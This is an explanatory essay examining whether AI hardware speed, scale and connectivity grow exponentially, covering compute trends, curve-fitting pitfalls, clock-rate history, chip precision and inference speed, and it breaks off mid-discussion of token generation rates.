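# Are the speed, scale and connectivity of AI hardware growing exponentially? The claim and the evidence

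## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

Artificial intelligence runs on chips, memory, networks, power supplies and buildings. A common claim is that this physical base, or substrate, is growing exponentially in speed, scale and connectivity, with no ceiling in sight. Exponential growth means growth by the same factor in every equal period. It can be fast or slow, because a quantity grows exponentially whether it doubles every year or every twenty years.

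The claim that AI hardware is growing exponentially developed from an older comparison between computers and brains, and treating the two as one claim causes much confusion.

### The physical base

Today's AI models are neural networks. Each is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the model processes huge numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A long word such as "unbelievable" may split into three tokens.

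Training and inference both consist of arithmetic. One operation on decimal numbers is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOPs it can perform per second, written FLOP/s. People in the field use "compute" loosely for the amount of arithmetic (FLOP), the rate (FLOP/s) and the machines themselves.

Most of those machines contain graphics processing units, or GPUs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, describes them in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) as chips that perform many calculations at the same time, which a traditional processor cannot do. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor, stacked in layers so that data has only a short way to travel, because a chip does no work while it waits for data. A GPU needs a server with ordinary processors and storage. Servers stand in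 racks, and a network of cables and switches, called the interconnect, joins the racks into a data centre. The owners of the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

Chips differ, so adding them up requires a common unit. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. For each type of chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on paper specifications and ignores memory and networking, which can matter a lot. On Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li reports an index that includes both. It shows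 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Brains and processors

The comparison with brains predates the present boom. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys what a mind running on a computer would gain over a human one. One advantage is serial speed, the rate at which one step follows another. A mind that runs 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month on it every year. Another is parallel power, the number of steps that run side by side. Sotala noted that recent computers were gaining mostly in parallel power, and cautioned that this can speed up a task only so far. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from *n* processors as 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the share of the work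 that can run in parallel. If *f* is 95%, a thousand processors finish the job about 20 times faster than one, and a million are hardly any faster than a thousand. Extra processors can still handle a larger problem in the same time, which is often what people want from them.

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known numbers for the comparison in his book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion clock cycles a second, which is ten million times as many. This ratio is rough because a clock cycle and a neuron's firing do different work. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres per second.

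Bostrom derived a limit on size from the gap in signal speed. Suppose that any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal travels 60 centimetres in half that time, so a brain would have to fit into about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could fill 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the volume of a dwarf planet. The other hardware advantages he lists are the number of computing elements (a skull holds just under 100 billion neurons, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse), storage, and a group that includes reliability and lifespan. He also lists five software advantages, including exact copying and shared memory. For example, a billion copies of a program could synchronise periodically, so that each had whatever any of them had learned in the past hour.

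Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, has made this last point about systems that already exist. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) wrote that thousands of identical copies can study different data and then average the changes to their weights, which is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) addressed speed, connectivity and scale together in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, writing that AI systems can act faster than humans, communicate at higher bandwidth, draw on immense computing resources and run in millions of copies.

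### From a comparison to a trend

All of these advantages could exist without any growth. If chip makers had stopped improving their products in 2014, a processor would still run ten million times faster than a neuron fires, and Bostrom's list would still be true. The gap can be written as a ratio *M*/*H*, where *M* is some capacity of machines and *H* is the matching human capacity. *H* hardly changes over a few decades, so the gap grows exponentially only if *M* does, and nobody can know that without measuring *M* repeatedly. On growth, Bostrom said only that hardware was improving rapidly and that its ultimate limits were vastly higher than those of brains.

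Mustafa Suleyman makes the boldest version of the claim in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026). He co-founded DeepMind and now works at Microsoft, which sells computing power, so he is well informed but has a commercial interest in the claim. According to the essay, training compute for the largest models has grown a trillionfold, from 10¹⁴ FLOP around 2010 to over 10²⁶ in 2025. This growth comes from faster chips, memory and links, and from clusters that have grown from two GPUs in 2012 to hundreds of thousands. Suleyman says without qualification that the explosion in compute will continue. He expects another thousandfold increase by the end of 2028 in effective compute, a measure that also counts gains from more efficient algorithms.

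The components have improved at different rates. Suleyman reports that a chip's processing power grew about eightfold in recent years and memory bandwidth about fourfold, and calls the latter "not quite exponential". But a fourfold rise can be just as exponential as an eightfold one, with a longer doubling time. The links between machines have improved even more slowly. InfiniBand, a widely used type of network, went from 200 gigabits per second in 2018 to 800 in 2025, or two doublings in seven years. Nvidia's leading chip went from 312 to 2,250 trillion FLOP/s between 2020 and 2024, nearly three doublings in four years.

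Suleyman has the trend without the brains, and Bostrom had the brains with hardly any trend. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, join them. Their subject is the path from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly as capable as a median human, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would outperform large groups of experts. The authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence:

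- faster input and output
- faster internal processing
- a larger working memory and more capacity to memorise
- the ability to move from one computer to another
- copying without loss
- sharing of experience at high bandwidth

They write that all six intensify with more compute, so the gap between humans and AI systems widens. Humans benefit from better computers too, but AI benefits disproportionately.

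Genewein and colleagues also estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, but this does not mean that the gap itself grows at that rate. More compute cannot improve on a lossless copy, and in principle it does not make a program that can already move between computers any more mobile. For speed of thought, they allow for diminishing returns. Amdahl's law gives one reason: ten times the chips may speed up a single line of reasoning by far less than ten times. The number of copies should track compute most closely, provided that each copy needs no more compute than before, but more advanced systems may well need more.

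### Is bandwidth an advantage?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has raised a different doubt, that a poor connection to the outside may be part of what made human intelligence what it is. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) defines an "embodiment factor", an agent's computing power divided by its communication bandwidth. A human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁸ operations per second and communicates at about 100 bits per second in speech or reading, which gives a factor of 10¹⁶. The factor for a desktop computer of the time was about 10.

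People can communicate only a small fraction of what they compute, so, according to Lawrence, they spend much of their intellectual power deciding what to communicate and modelling what others know and want. In one example, a man comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she understands that he knows about her mother. Almost no information has passed between them. A machine that could share everything would not need such models, and Lawrence likens such an agent to a mere sensor. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) similarly suggests that teaching and language may exist because people have so little time and bandwidth to pass on what they know.

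The numbers are uncertain. Lawrence puts a question mark beside the estimate for the brain, and Sotala cites an estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for running a mind, which would cut the human factor to 10¹². The factor for machines has also risen a little, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than link speed. On Suleyman's figures, a 2024 chip with an 800-gigabit link performs nearly 3,000 operations for every bit it can send over the network, which is still far below the human factor.

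Genewein and colleagues take the objection seriously. They reply that models trained on human data seem, at least to some degree, to pick up human abstractions, so a machine may inherit what it did not need to evolve. They call it unclear whether that is enough, and suspect that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would not reason its way to general relativity. New mathematical results from AI systems count against this doubt, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues cite. Borrowed concepts evidently let a system go well beyond what the people it learned from had worked out, though proving a theorem within an existing theory is different from inventing the theory. This dispute is about how much an intelligence gains from bandwidth. Whether bandwidth is growing is a separate question that measurement can settle.

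### What to measure, and how much to claim

"Speed", "scale" and "connectivity" are too vague to test until each has a unit of measurement. Deployment, meaning people's use of all three, belongs with them.

| Part of the claim | Quantity | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Arithmetic that one chip performs; text that a running model produces | FLOP/s; tokens per second |
| Scale | Computing power sold in a period, and the total so far; arithmetic that goes into training one model | H100-equivalents; FLOP |
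| Connectivity | Data moving between memory and chip, between chips, or between data centres; the delay before it arrives | Bits or bytes per second (bandwidth); seconds (latency) |
| Deployment | Work that models do for users | Tokens per month; number of users |

One of these quantities can improve without the others. If a factory doubles its output of an unchanged chip, scale grows but chip speed stays the same. A second cable between two data centres doubles the bandwidth, but no cable can cut the delay below the time light takes to travel between them. The quantities also overlap. H100-equivalents already multiply the number of chips by the speed of each, so combining a trend in chip speed with a trend in H100-equivalents counts the same progress twice.

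People who agree that AI hardware is "growing exponentially" may mean quite different things. The weakest claim is that growth has been exponential over some stated period, which records can confirm or refute. A stronger claim is that this growth will continue for some years, which depends on factories, electricity and money as well as on the past trend. The strongest is that growth is not near any limit.

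Suleyman asserts both the history and the forecast outright. He names energy as a constraint but sees no reason to think that the scaling laws, which link more compute to better models, are close to finished. Genewein and colleagues accept the history. They find it credible that effective compute will grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, but consider it equally possible that AI progress under the current approach will have reached its natural limits by then.

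The word "near" also needs care, because exponential growth closes the gap to a limit quickly. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year and the limit is *K* times the present level, the growth can last log *K* / log *g* years. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, it would reach a thousand times its present level in seven and a half years and a million times in about fifteen. Shortages of money, electricity or factory capacity could stop the growth sooner.

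## How can steady exponential growth be told from growth that is about to level off?

Growth normally slows before it reaches a limit, but the slowdown is almost invisible until the limit is close. Growth that will continue for decades can therefore look the same on a chart as growth that will start to level off in two years.

### Two curves that start out alike

Exponential growth follows the formula *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ × *g*ᵗ, where *x*₀ is the starting value, *t* the time in years and *g* the yearly growth factor. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log *x* = log *x*₀ + *t* log *g*, whose slope, log *g*, gives the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/ln *g* years, so a quantity that triples every year doubles every 7.6 months.

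Logistic growth levels off at a ceiling, *C*, and follows the formula *x*(*t*) = *C*/(1 + *A* × *g*⁻ᵗ), where *A* depends on how far below the ceiling the growth starts. The relative growth rate is ln *g* × (1 − *x*/*C*). Far below the ceiling, this rate is almost constant at ln *g*, so the curve is almost exponential. The rate is still 99% of ln *g* when the quantity reaches 1% of the ceiling, and 90% when it reaches 10%.

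The halfway point is ln((*C* − *x*)/*x*)/ln *g* years away. For a quantity that at first tripled every year and now stands at 10% of its ceiling, that is ln 9/ln 3, or only two years.

| Year | Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.4% | 2.99-fold |
| −2 | 1.2% | 2.98-fold |
| −1 | 3.6% | 2.93-fold |
| 0 | 10% | 2.80-fold |
| 1 | 25% | 2.50-fold |
| 2 | 50% | 2.00-fold |
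| 3 | 75% | 1.50-fold |
| 4 | 90% | 1.20-fold |

Suppose an analyst in year 0 has exact values for that year and the five before it, and fits a straight line to their logarithms. The line gives growth of 2.95-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.90 to 3.00, and accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation. Extended two years, the line is too high by a factor of 1.8. Extended four years, it reaches nearly eight times the ceiling. The narrow interval does not rule out such errors, because it measures how far the points scatter around a straight line and is calculated on the assumption that a straight line is the right shape.

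Three exact, evenly spaced values determine a logistic curve, so in principle the ceiling can already be calculated from the data. But in year 0 the quantity is only 10% below the pure exponential on which it started, and few estimates of AI hardware are that accurate. Nor does anybody know in advance that the curve is logistic. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that for epidemics, which also begin exponentially, nobody can calculate with certainty when the growth will halt until it does, even from error-free simulated data. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling is near. Evidence of a ceiling has to come from outside the series, for instance from the capacity of factories or power grids.

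### What a fitted doubling time measures

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, fitted exponential curves to a large collection of AI statistics. They took the logarithm of each series and fitted a straight line by least squares. Dividing ln 2 by the line's slope gives the doubling time, and dividing it by each end of the slope's confidence interval gives its range.

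| Quantity | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 5.3 (5.1–5.5) | 47 |
| Number of weights in leading models | 8.9 (7.2–11.6) | 40 |
| Installed computing power from Nvidia chips | 9.8 (9.5–10.1) | 24 |
| Private investment in generative AI | 11.3 (7.9–20.1) | 6 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI hardware | 22.7 (18.6–29.2) | 12 |
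| Private investment in AI of all kinds | 27.1 (23.0–32.9) | 12 |

Training compute grew nearly fivefold a year, while energy efficiency grew only about 1.4-fold. The table describes the past decade but not the present year, because its data end in 2024.

The 12 series that O'Neill and colleagues present also cannot show that exponential growth is the rule in AI. O'Neill and colleagues started with 298 series and kept the 158 in which an exponential curve fitted reasonably well and the doubling time was positive and fairly precise. They then chose the 12 from these. A series that had levelled off halfway would quite likely have been excluded.

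### Traps in the data

The choice of start date alone can change an estimated growth rate a lot. In data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models had grown 9.5-fold a year since June 2017. But language models started small and took until about 2020 to catch up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. After that, the training compute of the ten largest grew only about fivefold a year. Individual data points can also change the rate. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games, lowers the recent growth rate of the largest models from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

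Such differences compound. Estimates of the doubling time of the world's AI computing capacity recently rose from seven months to nine. Over five years, capacity would grow about 380-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 100-fold if it doubled every nine.

Records and averages can show different trends. Epoch AI counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute at its release. The training compute of these models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. An older definition, which picked out models well above the average of a two-year window, gives 3.7-fold a year from the same data. Across all notable models, training compute grew 4.1-fold a year. A record also cannot fall, so if the leading developers all trained smaller models for a year, a chart of records would go flat, while an average would drop.

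A slowdown shows up sooner in the computing power added each year than in the accumulated total. Suppose that annual sales of computing power have long grown 2.5-fold a year and then stay flat. If no chips wear out, the installed stock still grows by 60% in the first year and 38% in the next, even though sales have stopped growing. Accumulation also partly explains the almost perfect fit for installed Nvidia computing power. Each point includes all the earlier ones, which smooths the curve and makes the interval narrower than it should be.

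The unit used to measure a trend can change over time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the example of television sets, whose quality rose so much that the price of "one set" means little over the decades. For AI chips, the unit that changes is the operation. Chips can typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a chart of each chip's highest advertised speed shows a gain when the figures switch from 16-bit to 8-bit operations. The gain is real for models that tolerate the lower precision, but developers can repeat it only a few times, because each switch halves the number of bits.

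Measuring in a unit that is wrong by a constant factor does less harm than an error that grows over the years, because it leaves the doubling time unchanged. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long an expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that a plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows over time could arise if the experts timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

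Growth is most misleading when it is the product of several factors. Genewein and colleagues get tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying 1.5 (computing power per dollar), 2.5 (spending) and 3 (more efficient algorithms), then rounding down. Without the algorithmic gains, physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year and doubles about every six months. Spending accounts for more than two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If budgets stopped rising, the doubling time would lengthen to 20 months. Growth would still be exponential, but much slower than people usually mean by the term. This slowdown could not have been predicted from the earlier curve for total compute, so each factor needs its own chart.

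### Looking for a bend

Epoch AI tested whether some other shape describes training compute better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The alternatives were a line that changes slope at some date, a line with a jump in it, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI compared them mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. It also fitted each curve to nine tenths of the data at a time and predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples.

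For the 333 notable models, no alternative fit clearly better than a straight line. The straight line scored 1,352 (lower is better), hyperbolic growth 1,355, a change of slope 1,358 and a jump 1,361. But a change of slope scored better than the straight line in 42% of the resamples, and Epoch AI could not rule out that growth had accelerated.

The result was clearer for frontier models. Without the two AlphaGo systems, a line with a change of slope fit better than a straight line in every resample, while hyperbolic growth never did. Growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers had until then run small experiments on hardware that could have handled larger ones, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed big dedicated clusters, which take longer to expand. The best-documented trend in AI computing has therefore already slowed once and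 then continued exponentially at the lower rate, so a slowdown does not necessarily mean that growth is about to level off.

None of the curves that Epoch AI tried levels off. Trying a logistic curve, which does level off, would probably not have done much to settle whether growth is about to slow, because a ceiling has little visible effect on the data a few years before growth reaches it.

A harder test is to forecast data that were not used in the fit. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4-fold to 5-fold a year from there would lead to between 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023. Google released Gemini Ultra that month, and its training took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. However, the growth rate came from data that included the later models. Somebody who knew only the models before GPT-3 would have found growth of 3.2-fold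 a year for notable models or 6.9-fold for the frontier. Those rates lead to between 2 × 10²⁵ and nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for Gemini Ultra lies inside this range, but the range spans a factor of 15 after three and a half years.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons. The curve's inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling, fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the logistic curve, because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizons themselves, so the few longest ones dominate the fit, while METR had fitted logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits optimise different things, and say that the data alone cannot rule out either shape.

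Later measurements count against an early plateau. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve between two models released two and a half months apart, when the logistic curve should have been flattening. The twelve-hour estimate is noisy, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newer model. The full title of a November update by METR's staff, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The general problem of telling the trajectories apart also remains. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable models fit the horizons about equally well, with similar results for the past but very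 different forecasts.

Ge and colleagues' theoretical argument has held up better than the date they gave. They multiply several S-curves that take off one after another, and prove that the product grows rapidly until the last of them levels off. Early on, all the factors contribute to the growth rate, which then loses each factor's contribution as that factor matures. On this view, a long exponential trend in a technology is a succession of separate improvements, and it lasts as long as people keep finding the next one.

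### Is sustained exponential growth a strong assumption?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad calls sustained exponential growth "a very strong growth assumption". He argues that many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then shift to a slower pattern, such as logistic growth. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Current projections show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad expects growth to slow in a similar way wherever a process needs many inputs, because one bottleneck is enough to slow it. He also objects to arguments that sample the growth rate only early in a technology's life, when easy improvements are still available.

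Thorstad is arguing against the idea that the intelligence of self-improving machines will explode, which is a much bolder claim than one about chips. His own figures show that exponential growth in hardware can last half a century. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years. But he also cites an economic study which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The trend continued because the industry exponentially increased the people and money it put into research.

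*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well extrapolation predicts the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It fitted several formulas to the data up to a past date and compared their forecasts with what followed. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, forecast best. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially with time, was close behind. A more elaborate formula that combined the two fitted the past data well but forecast badly.

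Moore's law and Wright's law nearly tie because production of almost every one of these technologies also grew exponentially, and in that case the two laws predict practically the same costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is not much of a check. If production stopped growing, Moore's law would predict that costs keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's law would predict a slower decline. The price of AI computing may therefore depend on the growth in chip sales that it is supposed to help explain.

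Farmer and Lafond added a way to calculate how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. A forecast therefore starts from the latest value rather than the old trend line. For a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated growth rate. With five yearly changes, the typical error on the logarithmic scale is five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead. For transistors, the formula gives a typical error of about a factor of two after five years, and correlation between the shocks makes it somewhat larger.

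More than 6,000 such forecasts confirmed the pattern. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable, which matters for AI hardware. However, there is a selection effect, because Farmer and Lafond had excluded 13 of the original 66 technologies for showing no significant decline in cost. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The results also cover only unit costs, so they support extrapolating the price of computing for some years, but not the total amount that people will buy, which also depends on money and electricity.

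Forecasters can also underestimate progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which every method, including expert judgement, tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

Forecasts of AI progress have a similar recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, who have the best track record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard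 mathematics problems, at the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Todd attributes these misses to uncertainty in early 2025, when progress had recently sped up and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. Farmer and Lafond's rule of starting from the latest value would have avoided part of this error, but it doesn't specify which growth rate to use.

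The record covers only eighteen months, the kind of local sample that Thorstad warns about, and most of the forecasts concern capability or revenue, not hardware. The choice of measure also matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's trend with those measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times too long.

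Thorstad is right about the long run, since no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. But his presumption of a slowdown has been a poor predictor over periods of a few years. If an exponential trend has held for a decade and no one can name a bottleneck, it is more likely to continue than to slow over the next two to five years, though the forecast error grows each year. Beyond ten years, the fitted trend by itself is of little use for prediction.

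### Observations that would decide

In the logistic table, the yearly growth factor drops from 2.8 to 2.5 to 2.0 between 10% and 50% of the ceiling. This suggests treating two clear declines in a row, but not a single weak year, as a warning. The thresholds below are judgements, and they are useful because they are fixed before the data are in.

These observations would support the claim:

- Compute: the computing power of chips sold, counted at a fixed precision, at least doubles in each of the next two years.
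- Compute: a line fitted only to models released before 2025 predicts the training compute of the largest models of 2026 and 2027 within its error range.
- Bandwidth: for one type of link at a time, the data rate per chip keeps doubling over three product generations, at intervals that do not lengthen.
- Deployment: the number of tokens that the same companies process each month, under an unchanged counting rule, grows by a steady factor, and paid use grows along with it.

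These would undercut it:

- Compute: the yearly growth factor of new capacity falls clearly two years running, even if the installed stock still looks healthy.
- Compute: 18 months pass without a new record in training compute, when growth of fourfold a year implies an eightfold increase.
- Compute: most of the growth comes from a single factor, such as spending or lower precision, that has an identifiable end.
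- Bandwidth: the intervals between doublings lengthen, or total bandwidth grows only because there are more chips to connect.
- Deployment: use per person stops growing as the number of users levels off. A slowdown in the number of users alone would prove little, because the world's population sets a ceiling that everyone can see coming.

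## Are AI chips and the models that run on them getting faster?

"Faster" can mean that a chip finishes each step sooner, that it does more operations at once, or that a user waits less for an answer. These three kinds of speed no longer increase together. Clock rates have hardly risen in twenty years, but operations per second still grow exponentially. The speed at which users receive text has stayed flat for most people and jumped for those who pay for faster service.

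### Clock rates

A processor's clock is a signal that paces its circuits, and its rate limits how quickly one step can follow another. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz (million cycles a second) in 1978, and the Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz (billion cycles a second) in 2004. Clock rates had doubled every 2.7 years, and press articles predicted processors of 10 to 20 gigahertz. Today the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 gigahertz, and Nvidia's AI chips run at around 2 or less. If that pace had continued after 2004, a processor bought in 2026 would run at about 1,000 gigahertz.

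The rise depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. The heat from a switching transistor is proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock rate. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of *k* and lower the voltage by the same factor, *C* falls by a factor of *k* and *V*² by *k*². The clock rate can then rise by a factor of *k* while each transistor gives off 1/*k*² as much heat. Each transistor also takes up 1/*k*² as much area, so the heat per square millimetre of chip stays the same. With *k* at about 1.4, each generation had twice as many transistors per square millimetre, running 40% faster, for the same heat.

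Around 2005 the voltage stopped falling. Lowering the voltage at which a transistor switches on exponentially increases the current that leaks through it when it is off. With *V* fixed, shrinking transistors and raising the clock rate at the same pace as before would have doubled the heat per square millimetre in every generation, so chip makers kept shrinking transistors but left the clock rate roughly where it was. Clock rates therefore grew exponentially for decades and then levelled off within a few years, while the industry's other progress continued.

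### Operations per second

Designers used the extra transistors to do more operations at the same time. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers, because the multiplications within a grid do not depend on one another. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, had 15 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The GB300, on sale since 2025, has 208 billion on two pieces in one package, because each piece is already about as large as the printing equipment can make. Epoch AI estimates that performance rose roughly 200-fold, after correcting for the number of bits in each operation. The larger number of transistors accounts for a factor of 14. Most of the rest comes from circuits that only multiply small grids, and higher clock speeds contributed very little.

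Lower precision adds a further gain. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, but circuits for 4-bit numbers are much smaller, and trained models still work surprisingly well with the coarser numbers. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of FLOP/s, taken from Nvidia's specifications and, for whole racks, from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

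| Chip | On sale since | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,000 | 2,000 | – |
| GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

(Suleyman's figure of 2,250 trillion belongs to a slightly slower version of the GB200's chip.)

The highest speed figure for each chip rose 48-fold in five years, doubling every 11 months. At a constant 16 bits it rose eightfold, doubling every 20 months. The remaining factor of six, nearly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, comes from lower precision. The latest gain came entirely at 4 bits, where a GB300 is 50% faster than a GB200. It is no faster at 8 or 16 bits. Precision can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1, and those steps lose far more accuracy than the earlier ones did. Nvidia is now following Blackwell, the generation that includes the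 GB200 and GB300, with Rubin.

### What a dollar buys

Part of the gain in performance per chip comes from making chips bigger and more expensive. A GB300 has 200 times the performance of a P100, but after inflation it costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over nine years, or 49% a year.

Epoch AI found the same rate using different data. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it added up the performance of the AI chips sold (operations per second multiplied by bits per number) and divided the total by what buyers paid. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives this rate.

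The close agreement is partly luck, because the quarterly series is not a smooth curve. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. Individual chips hardly get cheaper. In Epoch AI's data, the price of an H100 falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and most other chips keep a single price throughout. Nearly all of the growth therefore comes from buyers moving to a new generation, and three years of data contain only one big move. A year of flat price-performance is to be expected between generations, so it is poor evidence that progress has stopped.

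Profit margins also affect performance per dollar. Epoch AI prices Google's TPU v6e at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's chips at what customers pay Nvidia, which includes a large margin. On that basis, at the end of 2025 the TPU v6e gave 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times. Competition could cut margins and raise performance per dollar for a while without any advance in engineering, and a shortage of chips could hold it down.

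### Why one user's tokens cannot be sped up at will

A chip that does more operations per second does not necessarily produce an answer sooner. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a thousand chips cannot generate the next thousand tokens simultaneously. The system also has to read the model's weights from memory at every step.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The memory in a rack of 72 GB200 chips can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. If nothing else took time, the model could run about 1,150 steps a second on that rack.

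Real systems are slower. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. In the best fit, memory reached 30% of its rated bandwidth and each step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. A step then takes about 7.9 milliseconds (0.87/0.3 + 5), which allows roughly 127 steps a second.

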